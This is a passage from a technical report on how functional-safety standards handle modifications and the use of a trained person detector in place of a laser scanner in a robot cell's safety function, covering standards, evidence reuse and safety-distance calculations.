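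The level also affects how convincing the repeated checks must be. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, uses the standard's informal scale of rigour. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, evidence with few objective criteria, such as tests chosen by judgement, can be enough. At SIL 3, a project should meet objective criteria where these are available. It can re-verify a change against measurable targets, such as the share of the code that the tests exercise. SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available, which may mean a formal proof.

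At every SIL, assessors using the guide should find a formal process that includes re-verification, revalidation of the complete system and regression testing. They should also find an impact analysis that they can trace to a particular change request. A SIL 1 supplier therefore needs a procedure for full revalidation, even though the 1997 table contains no recommendation about using it.

These rules are likely to carry over into the next edition, because IEC's draft third edition of Part 3 keeps a clause on software modification under the same number.

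The table assumes that engineers can tell which modules have been changed, which are affected by the change, and which are neither. Engineers can do this for the shutdown program because they can read it and see where each value goes. When a camera replaces the scanner, they can still sort whole components this way. The sensor changes, the controller receives a signal from a new source, and the contactors stay the same. But the trained detector has no comparable modules inside it for engineers to separate.

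### Rules for process plants and machines

IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems, the process industry's name for the sensors, logic and final elements that perform its safety functions. Clause 17 of IEC 61511-1 (2016) requires the people who run the equipment to have a procedure for authorising changes and to analyse the effect on functional safety before they modify anything. If the change could affect safety, they return to the first lifecycle phase it affects.

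On some points this standard is stricter or more explicit than IEC 61508. The plant must complete a functional safety assessment before it begins to modify the system, whereas the general deadline in IEC 61508 is later, when the hazards become present. The plant's records must include the tests showing that the change did not harm the unmodified parts. Managers should also inform and train affected staff. Otherwise, operators who know that the old scanner stopped the robot for everything might trust a camera in situations it wasn't designed for.

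For software, IEC 61511 calls for full validation and a proof test of each safety function affected by any change to the application program, whatever the SIL. A proof test is a periodic test that looks for hidden faults. The plant may do less only if a suitable review and partial testing confirm that engineers designed the change to the updated safety requirements and implemented it correctly. By contrast, Table A.8 of IEC 61508 lets a SIL 1 project decide for itself whether to do more than the minimum.

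A note to the clause also suggests reviewing changes outside the safety system, whether to the ordinary control system, other equipment or operating conditions. Such changes can alter how often the plant needs the safety function and, as with the pressure tank, the SIL that function must meet.

According to its *Discipline guidance*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recognises IEC 61511 as relevant good practice when it assesses whether a process site complies with the law, so these requirements can matter in an inspection.

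IEC 62061 is one of the two standards the builder of the robot cell can use. Its current consolidated version, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers modification in clause 4.5, among the rules on managing functional safety. The standard also sorts software into levels, and levels 1 and 2 each have a separate process for managing modifications. The level 2 lifecycle has two stages that level 1 lacks, software system design and integration testing, so a change that goes back to the design stage goes through more steps at level 2.

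### Replacement in kind

Plants replace worn parts so often that a full change procedure each time would be impractical. The process safety rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, 29 CFR 1910.119, exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The rule covers workplaces that handle listed hazardous chemicals above set quantities. Employers there need written procedures for managing any other change to chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. Before each such change, they must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

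The exemption therefore depends on the quality of the specification. Suppose the specification for the tank's pressure sensor gives a measuring range, an accuracy, a response time and a maximum rate of dangerous failure. A sensor from another manufacturer that meets all four could count as a replacement in kind. If the specification leaves out the failure rate, a much less reliable sensor could also qualify, and the shutdown function might miss its target without the replacement having gone through management of change.

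If the robot cell were subject to the US rule, a vague specification would be a weak basis for exempting a camera. The owner might argue that a trained detector satisfies design papers that ask only for "a device that detects a person at the open side". But design papers normally state the type of device, its detection range, its response time and the standards it meets, and a camera would not match several of those entries. Rewriting the entries to suit the camera would itself be a change to the design.

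IEC 61511 takes much the same approach in a note on spare parts. The note explains "in kind" as "like for like", and plants can manage any other replacement as a modification of the safety system. "Like for like" is narrower than the American definition, since two sensors can meet the same specification without being alike. Because this wording appears only in a note, it is guidance rather than a requirement.

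### An identical scanner, new firmware and a camera

Suppose the robot cell's scanner breaks and a technician replaces it with one of the same model, with the same hardware and software versions and the same settings. This is maintenance, so the procedure for changes doesn't apply. The design and the evidence about it have stayed the same. In the maintenance model in IEC's draft of Part 1, the equipment is still revalidated after every repair before it returns to normal operation. Here that would mean checking that the new scanner stops the robot at the right distance.

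The technician needs to check that a replacement is identical, because manufacturers can alter a product without renaming it. If the certificate lists hardware and software versions, the technician can compare them with the label. Repeated failures can also turn maintenance into modification. If scanners break more often than the original calculation assumed, then under the same model the maintenance reports lead to a revised risk analysis and a request for a change.

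Suppose the scanner stays in place but its manufacturer issues new firmware, the software built into the device. This is a modification, because IEC 61508 treats every software change as one. The manufacturer does most of the work. It has to analyse the impact, verify the changed and affected modules, and validate the result as far as the safety integrity level requires. The 61508 Association adds that the plan for the change should cover every installation of the software, which may be spread over many sites. If the scanner is certified, its certificate must also be updated through an assessment, according to Stålhane and colleagues.

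The owner's share of the work depends on what the firmware does. If it only corrects the text on a display, a short impact analysis and a test of the stop function may be enough. If it improves dust filtering but makes the scanner respond 50 milliseconds later, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second gets 8 centimetres further before it responds, so the engineers have to move the boundary outward by at least that much. They would return to the boundary design and repeat the later phases for it, but leave the hazard analysis and the SIL unchanged.

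Replacing the scanner with a camera and a trained person detector is a modification under IEC 61508 and IEC 62061. The camera is not a like-for-like replacement, because it differs in hardware, software and physical principle, and it would not meet a specification written for a laser scanner. The owner cannot avoid the modification procedure by arguing that the standards' rules on change never mention trained models, since switching to a radar sensor with conventional software would also count as a modification. IEC 61511 would treat a similar swap in a process plant the same way, and the US rule would require the employer to manage it as a change. EU machinery law uses a separate test, whether the modification is "substantial", to decide if the owner takes on the duties of a manufacturer.

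The rules leave open how far back in the project the owner's engineers must go. Here they must return at least to the detailed safety requirements, because the old specification never had to define what counts as a person. The scanner stopped the robot for any object, but someone now has to write down which postures, clothing and lighting the detector must handle, and how much of a body must be visible. The engineers could argue for returning only to the design of the sensor subsystem, since the safety function, its SIL and the rest of the chain stay the same, but that would leave out the new requirements.

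The review may have to return to the hazard analysis. The scanner also stopped the robot for empty carts. If the arm could strike a cart and throw it at someone outside the fence, the scanner was accidentally protecting people from a hazard that the original analysis may never have listed. Only a new hazard analysis would reveal this, and if it did, the owner would need a safety function for carts as well as one for people.

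## Do the standards allow a learned component inside a safety function?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, has one entry on artificial intelligence (AI), in Part 3, the software part. Some readers take the entry as a warning about one unusual design technique, and others take it as a ban on all AI at SIL 2 and above.

### The 2010 entry

Table A.2 of Part 3 grades techniques for software architecture, meaning how a program is split into parts and handles faults. Row 5 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, so a project that uses it at those levels must justify the choice.

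Fault correction is a narrow use of AI. If dirt covers part of the scanner's window in the robot cell, an ordinary safety scanner treats this as a fault and stops the robot. A scanner with AI fault correction might instead estimate from its remaining measurements whether anyone is there and, if not, let the robot continue. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reads the entry in this sense. It connects the entry with dynamic reconfiguration, where a system rearranges itself in response to a fault, and argues that such a use would make the control system unpredictable. The person detector does the sensor's normal job and neither corrects faults nor reconfigures the system, so the entry, read literally, does not cover it.

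Part 7 of the standard describes each technique in the tables. According to its text on AI, which the 2020 paper reproduces, AI can support fault forecasting, fault correction and maintenance very efficiently, because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them. This describes software that reasons from written rules. A trained detector has no such rules, so the committee probably did not have anything like it in mind.

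*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) nevertheless reads row 5 as a general statement that AI is not recommended at SIL 2 or above. It supports this with another table in Part 3, which links techniques to the properties that safety software should have. AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, free of design faults, understandable, predictable and testable. According to the paper, the standards for railway software, process plants and machinery are just as rigid, and nuclear and aviation standards ban AI at high integrity levels. The only exception it identifies is ISO 26262 for road vehicles, which never mentions AI and so does not prohibit it.

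This reading goes beyond the words of the entry, but it describes a real obstacle. The listed properties matter for all safety software, and most are hard to achieve with a trained detector. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like, or find a design fault by reading millions of parameters. Even if a project set row 5 aside, it would still face tables of highly recommended techniques designed for code that engineers wrote to a specification. The 2010 edition doesn't prohibit the detector at SIL 2, but it gives an assessor very little to judge it by.

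Until recently, other documents did not fill the gap. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for workplace AI, looked at a 2020 report on trustworthy AI by the international standards bodies. It found that, for safety-critical functions, the report refers only to classic safety functions such as light barriers. In the robot cell, this would mean leaving the scanner in place.

### Six usage levels

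ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), published in January as technical report TR 5469, addresses the question directly. It acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, it contains information but no requirements, so manufacturers cannot comply with it as they do with IEC 61508. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2024).

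TR 5469 sorts each use of AI by what the AI does in relation to the safety function, and by how far engineers can justify the technology. The first scale has six usage levels:

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make the function's decisions automatically | The detector decides when the robot stops |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make those decisions | A model checks the scanner for signs of wear |
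| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically, and has no part in its operation | An AI tool writes the controller's stop program |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes the scanner's diagnostic program |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | AI steers carts and sends some of them across the boundary |
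| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two and control the AI's behaviour | A camera on its own network counts finished castings |

Level C matters because a safety function has to handle the hazards that the rest of the plant creates. Suppose the owner of the pressure tank lets a learned controller run the outlet valve, and dangerous pressure rises then happen once every two years instead of once every ten. With one worker at risk, the required PFD falls from 0.002 to 0.0004, so the shutdown function needs SIL 3 instead of SIL 2, even though it contains no AI.

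The boundary between levels C and D is easy to misjudge. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents a model that helps operators see how leaked gas will spread. The paper places the model at level D because an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. That is reasonable if only the equipment is considered. But if operators trusted a wrong prediction and delayed closing a valve by hand, the shutdown system would face more demands, and level C would fit better. A claim to level D therefore has to cover how people use the AI's output as well as how the equipment is connected.

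### Three technology classes

The second scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not fully sufficient for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the technology the necessary properties. For class III, neither the existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough.

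The class depends on the particular model and its task. ISO/IEC describes the favourable case, in which scientists already understand how a function's inputs relate to its outputs. For example, a small model might learn from measurements how the pressure in the tank rises with temperature. Engineers can plot its predictions over the whole operating range and compare them with the physics of gases, which supports placing the model in class I. They have no comparable theory for checking a model that detects people in images.

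Together, the two scales give a rough answer for each use:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply a suitable set of requirements, including additional methods | No known set of methods reduces the risk enough |
| D | No special requirements for the AI | No special requirements for the AI | No special requirements for the AI |

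Even at level D, the ordinary rules of functional safety still apply to the system around the AI.

For technology outside class I, TR 5469 proposes a "three-stage realization principle". The stages are acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and from human knowledge, and using the model to produce outputs. At each stage, the project selects the properties it needs, sets acceptance criteria for them, and chooses methods to show that it has met those criteria.

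In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on TR 5469, Mariani (2023) lists questions that such criteria have to settle: what a correct output is, which inputs the evaluation covers, and when verification is complete. Mariani also distinguishes performance measures for pixels, single images, sequences of images and whole datasets. In the robot cell, a detector that labels 99.9% of pixels correctly could still miss a worker at the far edge of the picture. But missing someone in one image may be harmless if the detector finds them in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. The measure closest to the safety function is the time from a person's entry to the stop signal, and measuring it requires sequences of images.

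TR 5469 also covers protective architectures, and *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows a version adapted for process plants. Simple logic keeps the trained function's output within set limits, while a supervisor, either a person or a device, monitors that output. If the output leaves the safe range, the supervisor switches to a backup that does little more than bring the plant to a safe state.

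This works well for a valve, since a rule can forbid any opening above 80%, but less well for the person detector. The detector outputs either "person" or "no person", and both are normal values, so no limit can catch a wrong "no person". To catch one, a supervisor would need its own information about the open side of the cell, from a radar or from the laser scanner that the owner wants to remove.

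### Where the person detector fits

The detector belongs at usage level A1 because the controller and contactors act on its output, and no person checks the decision before the robot stops or keeps moving.

The detector's class is harder to determine. It cannot be class I, because existing techniques do not show whether a network of this kind has learned the right thing. The supplier would have to argue for class II. The fixed camera, the unchanging floor, lighting that the owner can control and the frozen model would all help. If the model kept learning in use, its behaviour would drift from what the engineers had tested, which ISO/IEC warns would undermine the verification. If the supplier could not name methods that show the detector finds crouching, partly hidden or unusually dressed workers, the detector would be class III, and TR 5469 would offer no way to use it at level A1.

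The scheme is also less precise than the SIL scale. ISO/IEC calls its overview of the risk for each combination of class and usage level qualitative. A class II detector needs additional methods at both SIL 1 and SIL 3, but a supplier cannot tell from its class and usage level how much more convincing the results must be at SIL 3.

### The third edition and TS 22440

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the technology classes, which Part 4 defines. A sentence in IEC's draft scope for Part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. The sentence does not mention class III.

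A note to the same scope lets the SIL concept apply to hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore claim SIL 2 for the camera's hardware even if the detector running on it were class III, but the claim would not cover failures to recognise people.

IEC's draft scope for Part 3 is worded differently. It applies the software requirements to classes I, II and III, and mentions TS 22440 only in a note. Read alone, this would include software that, by the definition in TR 5469, nobody yet knows how to justify. The IEC voting draft lists class I in one sub-item and classes II and III in another, which would be pointless if all three were treated the same way. The most likely explanation is an editing mistake, perhaps left over from a version that excluded classes II and III, but the draft does not explain the wording. A manufacturer planning ahead would do better to assume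 that the stricter wording of Part 1 applies.

Neither part adds methods for trained software. According to the foreword of IEC's voting draft, Part 3 covers AI only through the scope's references to external guidance. Judging by its headings, the draft's annex called "Data Driven Systems" concerns software that engineers adapt by setting parameters, an older practice that is different from training a model.

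The edition is almost finished and should appear in early 2027. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. In its list of main changes for Part 1, IEC calls the new text on AI a "clarification" of the scope. The equivalent list for Part 3 no longer mentions AI, although AI came first in the voting draft's list.

TS 22440 is further behind. It is to have three parts:

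- Part 1 contains requirements. According to the German standards body's project record, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. Projects are to use it together with the applicable functional-safety standards.
- Part 2 contains guidance on the same subjects, as the British standards body describes in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.
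- Part 3 contains examples of application.

BSI says the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and covers machine learning in particular detail. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to the record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A committee draft must go through another vote before publication.

If the third edition comes out first, its route for class II software will depend on an unpublished technical specification. The supplier of the person detector could prepare from the drafts but could not demonstrate compliance. A technical specification also has a lower status than a full international standard. Committees use one when a subject is still developing and they expect to revise the requirements.

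### The IET's guidance

For now, developers who want to use AI in a safety function have to build much of the safety justification themselves. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, produced guidance on this, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), with a working group that included former safety inspectors. Its central point is that the methods for building AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Developers will therefore need alternative safety arguments where they can't show that AI complies with accepted good practice.

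British regulators normally expect a developer to show that a system is safe by following recognised standards. The IET explains that where none exist, the developer can argue from first principles, and should take a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe and much is uncertain. For a conventional sensor, the owner of the robot cell could argue that the supplier followed the techniques for SIL 2. An alternative argument for the detector would have to start from the hazard. The owner might claim that the detector finds people in every posture the specification lists, that a second device covers the postures it is known to miss, and that the robot stops when the picture is too dark to use, and would need separate evidence for each claim.

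The IET organises the work under ten "pillars of assurance":

1. Hazard analysis and risk assessment
2. Specification and architecture
3. Data
4. Machine learning
5. Verification, validation and assurance
6. Security
7. Algorithmic behaviour
8. Human factors
9. Maintenance and operation
10. Legal and ethical considerations

The pillars supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it, and they can conflict with each other. If the supplier makes the detector very sensitive, it will miss fewer people but also stop the robot for more carts, and workers who are tired of false stops may look for a way to bypass the detector. The IET asks developers to explain in the argument for the whole system how they resolved such conflicts.

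In a hazard analysis, teams usually work through a list of prompts such as "too late" or "none" and ask what would happen if a function failed in that way. The IET suggests adding failures typical of AI, including inaccurate predictions and distribution shift, which occurs when conditions in use differ from the training data. It also recommends inviting a data scientist, who in the robot cell example might ask whether the training images included anyone in a winter coat. A controls engineer might not think to ask that.

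Many applications will also need what the IET calls a "safety jacket", a layer of fixed rules that prevents the AI from acting outside safe limits. A project that modifies an AI system should carry out the impact analysis that IEC 61508 requires and reconsider the pillars at the relevant lifecycle phase. The IET recommends TR 5469 as a guide to how much a given use of AI could affect safety.

When the IET wrote its guidance, it found no agreed body of knowledge on what makes a process sufficient to assure the safety of AI. It also warned that following the guidance alone may not satisfy the law. A builder can use the ten pillars to find gaps in an argument, but not to prove that the argument is good enough.

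### Too restrictive or too loose?

One complaint is that the standards keep out technology that could protect people better. The IET partly agrees. It thinks the benefit of AI may well outweigh an occasional error where a wrong decision would do little harm, or where AI can detect dangers that no earlier device could. For example, if a worker leaned in from a step over the low beam of the cell's laser scanner, the scanner would miss them but a camera could see them. A general bar on AI from SIL 2 upward would rule out that improvement without any comparison of the risks with and without it.

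Myklebust and colleagues call IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" in this area and suggest using a safety case, because a structured argument can cover matters the standard does not. They list the work that existing standards leave out, such as preparing data, training the model and watching for drift during operation. They expect AI to be used inside a process plant's safety functions only in rare cases.

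Class II may instead be too easy to claim. The developer is the first to judge whether suitable methods exist, and TR 5469 sets no pass mark. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the technique tables in standards such as IEC 61508 are insufficient for AI. It suggests new tables for particular kinds of AI, graded by SIL, with measures as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for programmed software at the same level. This equivalence is a sensible aim but difficult to check, because IEC 61508 cites no failure data even for the traditional techniques.

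Railway engineers have a more direct reason for caution. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI is not currently in use where higher SILs apply, and that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, far short of what those levels demand. The comparison is loose, because accuracy is measured per decision and the SIL limits are set in failures per hour, but the gap is still very large after conversion. If people enter the robot cell five times an hour and the detector misses one entry in a hundred, it fails dangerously 0.05 times an hour, which is 50,000 times the limit for SIL 2. A real detector processes many successive images of each person, so it should miss a far smaller share of entries than of single images, but its supplier would have to show how much smaller.

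Much of the disagreement is about whether adequate methods exist for a particular task, and the answer may differ between a fixed camera in one factory and a train running through open country. The owner of the robot cell could present a class II argument to an assessor now, but the assessor would have no finished standard to judge it against. Or the owner could keep the scanner as the safety function and use the camera only to slow the robot when someone approaches, which would move the AI from level A1 to level C. That would be much easier to justify, but the scanner would still stop the robot for every passing cart.

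## Which evidence still holds after a learned component replaces a conventional one?

The owner of the robot cell now has to do the impact analysis that the change procedure requires. The file on the stop function holds about a dozen kinds of evidence. Some of it concerns the whole cell, some only the scanner, and the rest the parts that stay in place: the safety controller, the two contactors, and the brakes in the robot's joints, which clamp when the power goes off.

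The table applies when the supplier has frozen the model, the camera covers the open side from above, and the fence, the robot's speed and the work in the cell stay the same.

| Item | Evidence held for the scanner | Does it still hold? | What the owner needs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | List of hazards at the open side and their causes | Mostly | A review that adds missed people as a cause and looks for hazards the scanner covered by accident |
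| Required SIL | Risk graph result of SIL 2 | Yes, while the use of the cell stays the same | Confirmation that severity, exposure and demand rate have not changed |
| Detection specification | Smallest and darkest object the scanner must detect | No | A description of the people, postures, clothing and lighting the detector must handle |
| Failure-mode analysis | List of component faults and their effects | No | A new list for the camera's electronics, and an analysis of wrong outputs that involve no fault |
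| Self-diagnosis | Tests showing that the scanner finds its own faults and switches off | No | New tests for camera faults, and another way to deal with missed people |
| Hardware failure rate | The scanner's PFH | No | The camera's PFH and a new total for the chain |
| Common-cause analysis | Causes that could disable two channels together | Only for the controller and contactors | An analysis of lighting, clothing and data gaps that affect every copy of the model |
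| Software verification | Reviews and tests of the scanner's firmware | No | Ordinary verification of the program that runs the model, and separate evidence on the data and trained parameters |
| Response time | The scanner's response time and the robot's measured stopping time | Only the stopping time | The camera's slowest response and a new safety distance |
| Validation tests | Tests with a rod at the boundary | No | Tests with people in the specified conditions |
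| Security | Control over who can change the scanner's settings | No | Protection for the model file, the training data and any network connection |
| Controller, contactors and brakes | Failure data, program reviews and test records | Yes, while their signals and loads stay the same | A check of the interface and a test of the complete chain |

### What "detect a person" leaves out

The manufacturer of a laser scanner does not have to define a person, because IEC 61496-3, the standard for such scanners, defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone. Manufacturers often express this capability as an object size and a reflectivity. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series*, for example, lists a smallest detectable diameter of 30 to 150 mm, depending on the setting, for objects that reflect at least 1.8% of the light. At the 70 mm setting,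 a leg in black trousers and a table leg of the same thickness both normally exceed these minimums, so the scanner stops the robot for either.

These two numbers also keep the testing manageable. A technician can move the thinnest, darkest test piece that the specification allows around the zone. If the scanner detects that piece everywhere, the physics of reflected light gives good reason to expect it to detect anything thicker or brighter.

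Nobody can make such a test piece for the trained detector, because people cannot be ranked from hardest to easiest to recognise. A tall worker near the camera fills more of the picture than a short one at the back, but the detector may miss the tall worker because a sheet of plywood hides their shoulders. The engineers can and should list postures, clothes and lighting conditions, but they cannot show that the list is complete. It might well omit crawling. In a field test described in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, 41 of 43 school pupils crawled under an invisible detection zone that began 300 mm above the floor. A scanner that sweeps just above the floor would catch them, but a detector trained mostly on pictures of people standing up might miss them.

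Conventional specifications have gaps too. The IET gives the example of a rule that no vehicle may pass a red traffic light, which doesn't account for a broken light or a police officer waving traffic through. Engineers can trace a surprising result in conventional software to the rule that caused it and correct that rule, but with a trained detector they may be unable to explain the result or identify the case that was missing.

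The existing standards for protective sensors fit the detector badly. IEC 61496-3 does not address complex classification of the detected object, and it excludes devices that use light they did not emit themselves, as an ordinary camera does. ISO 13855, which covers the positioning of safeguards, names two kinds of camera-based device in its scope, one using a reference pattern and the other stereo vision. Neither technique needs a trained model to recognise a human figure. The closest match is the technical specification IEC TS 62998-3, which gives guidance on algorithms for sensors that protect people, with one flowchart for algorithms based on requirements and another for those based on training data. A supplier can use it to organise the work, but the flowcharts do not determine how varied the images should be, for example how many kinds of raincoat they should include.

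Most of the old validation results no longer apply once the old specification is replaced. A rod no longer works as a test piece, so the owner needs to test with people, or with dummies that the supplier has shown to be a fair substitute, in the listed conditions. The scanner's manufacturer also tested it against lamps, background reflections and a second scanner of the same type, which showed that it can ignore stray light. A camera depends on ambient light, so it needs different tests, such as low sun through an open door or a lamp that fails at night.

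IEC's committee recommends independent expert review even for scanners, because so much depends on analysis and specialised measurement. It considers a device unsuitable for safety use unless a high level of confidence can be established. A trained detector would have to meet that standard without the fixed test pieces that help a scanner meet it.

### Data as part of the design

The scanner's firmware contains rules that an engineer wrote, such as switching off the output when two successive scans detect something inside the boundary. Test engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests run. Low coverage is a warning because an untested branch may contain a mistake.

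Code coverage provides very little evidence about a trained model. The program that runs the model consists largely of loops that multiply image values by stored parameters and add up the results. Processing one photograph of an empty floor can run nearly every line, so coverage can be close to 100% before anyone has checked whether the detector can find a person.

The detector's parameters come from the training images, so the images are part of the design. If they include nobody in a hooded raincoat, the gap can have the same effect as a missing rule in the firmware. The IET describes the quality and completeness of the data as a potentially significant source of systematic failures. According to ISO/IEC, adding more examples of familiar cases can also steer a model away from behaviour that is rare but real. For example, if the supplier adds 100,000 pictures of people walking upright, the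 detector could get worse at finding people who crouch.

Records about the data therefore have to do part of the job that design documents do for the firmware. They should show where the images came from, who marked the people in them, how the supplier checked the marks, and which of the specified conditions the images cover. The IET also asks for test data to be independent of training data, and suggests that separate teams could handle development and testing. Without independent test data, a model can score well by memorizing its training images. This can happen by accident if the supplier splits a video into frames and puts neighbouring frames in different sets.

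Some of the software evidence has to be new, but it is of a familiar type. The program that reads the camera, runs the model and switches the outputs is ordinary code, and the supplier can verify it with the techniques in IEC 61508. The IET adds that developers can assure even a neural network's learning algorithm against conventional standards. Those standards do not cover the parameters that the algorithm produces.

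Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the difficulty mathematically. Let f be the trained model and g the true function, which gives the correct answer for every possible input. The model is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. Nobody knows g in full, so engineers cannot compare the two in the way they compare a program with its specification. They can, however, define how often the model is wrong:

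P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x, where 1(x) is 1 if the model gives a wrong answer for x and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs. Freezing the model fixes 1(x), because the same input always gets the same answer, but Pr(x) depends on the factory.

Suppose the detector misses one entry in 10,000 by people in ordinary clothes and one in 50 by people in dark winter coats. If 1% of entries involve such coats, it misses about one entry in 3,300 overall. If the company turns down the heating and the share rises to 30%, the detector misses about one in 165. It now fails about twenty times as often, even though the supplier has not changed the model and every document about it is still accurate. The owner therefore has to record the conditions behind any test result and keep checking that they still apply. The scanner's specification required much less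 of this recording and checking, because a winter coat makes a leg no harder to detect as long as the coat reflects enough light.

### Failures without a fault

A failure-mode analysis lists how each part can break and what happens next. An annex to IEC's scanner standard lists single faults in the device's electrical equipment, for testing how the device performs under fault conditions. Failure-mode analysis suits a device whose dangerous failures start with a broken part, and the camera's supplier can apply it to the lens, image sensor, processor and memory.

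But the detector can miss a person while all of these work properly. Besides distribution shift, the IET lists causes such as a model giving too much weight to a condition that happened to be common in the training data. It calls the wider problem of deficiencies in the intended function "safety of the intended function", for which car makers already have their own standard, ISO 21448. The robot cell needs an analysis of these deficiencies alongside the ordinary one.

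The same difference undermines the evidence on self-diagnosis. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* covers a typical check, reference contour monitoring. The scanner keeps measuring the distance to something fixed, such as a door frame, and switches off if that distance changes, because somebody has probably moved the scanner. A camera can have similar checks for a dark, blurred, frozen or shifted picture.

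A missed person triggers none of them, because "no person" is a normal output. Many models supply a confidence score with each answer, and a supplier could make the robot stop whenever the score is low. That helps only if the score drops when the detector is wrong, which the supplier would have to demonstrate, since models can give a wrong answer with a high score. Another option is to use a separate conventional sensor as a monitor.

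The figures for random hardware failures are much easier to update. A scanner in the DirectIndustry catalogue has a PFH of 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is 9% of the limit for SIL 2. Suppose the controller adds 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the contactors 5 × 10⁻⁸, for a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If a camera with a PFH of 3 × 10⁻⁷ replaces the scanner, the controller and contactor figures still hold, and the total rises to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is still within SIL 2. The camera might also have a safe failure fraction of 95%, enough for SIL 2 without a backup, but neither this fraction nor the PFH includes people the camera misses while its hardware is working.

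Adding a second camera with the same model helps less than it would if the cameras failed independently, because grey overalls against a grey floor or low sunlight can make both miss the same entry. Suppose each camera misses one entry in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same entry about once in a million. But if a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both cameras, they miss about one entry in 10,000 together, a hundred times more. A different viewing angle or a different model may help, though two models trained on the same images can share the same gaps. The old common-cause analysis for the contactors still holds, because clothing and lighting don't affect whether the two switches weld shut.

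Combining results from repeated images has a similar limit. The system in Pai's example, which warns pilots on the ground about no-entry signs, collects results from 12 images before it decides whether a sign is there. Suppose the person detector misses a worker in one image out of ten. If its errors were independent, it would miss the worker in four successive images only once in 10,000 times. But four successive images of someone crouching still are almost identical, and a frozen model will tend to repeat its error, so the real figure could be close to one in ten.

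### The safety distance

The boundary at the open side has to be far enough from the arm for the robot to stop before anyone who crosses it can reach the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a German maker of safety equipment, gives the formula from the 2024 edition:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the distance in millimetres, and K is the speed of approach, which is 1,600 mm per second for walking. T, the total time until the machine stands still, is the sum of the safety devices' response time, the time the machine needs to stop, and a tolerance. D allows for how far a person can reach past the protective device, and Z allows for measurement errors and similar effects. DGUV tested 20 people at a simulated robot workstation and confirmed the assumed walking speed.

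Suppose the old scanner responded in 60 ms, the figure Keyence gives for a setting that uses two scans. The new camera takes 30 pictures a second, and its supplier guarantees a response only after four pictures because the detector may miss a person in the first. Four pictures take 133 ms and the computer needs another 27 ms, so the camera responds in 160 ms. This is 100 ms slower than the scanner, so the boundary has to move outward by 0.1 s × 1,600 mm/s = 160 mm, even if nothing else in the formula changes.

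The robot's measured stopping time still holds, because the camera does not affect how fast the contactors open or the brakes grip. The method for measuring the total time, T, is less safe to reuse. According to Pilz, engineers measure T ten times and use the highest value. Ten measurements are reasonable for a device whose response time varies little, but the detector's response time may depend on who walks in. Ten entries by the same technician in good light would not reveal if it needed twice as many images to detect someone in a dark coat.

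Other terms in the formula can matter more than the 100 ms. DGUV gives the example of an industrial robot with a camera system or 3D laser scanner above it, assuming a total time of 0.3 s and a position error of 50 mm. If the device detects objects of 55 mm, it can normally pick up an arm from the elbow, and the required distance is 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 mm. If it detects only objects of 200 mm, the calculation has to allow for a whole outstretched arm, and the distance becomes 480 + 850 + 50 + 200 = 1,580 mm. This increase of 607 mm is almost four times the increase caused by the slower response.

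A detector that recognises people only when it can see their head and shoulders could need even more distance, and the supplier has no standard test piece to derive it from. The owner would have to measure how far people get before the detector reacts, for many people and many ways of walking in.

The engineers should also check the original calculation before adding to it. An earlier DGUV study looked at how companies set up laser scanners, because the detection zones sometimes had the wrong dimensions in practice. If the old boundary was 200 mm too close, moving it outward by 160 mm would still leave it too close.

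### Security

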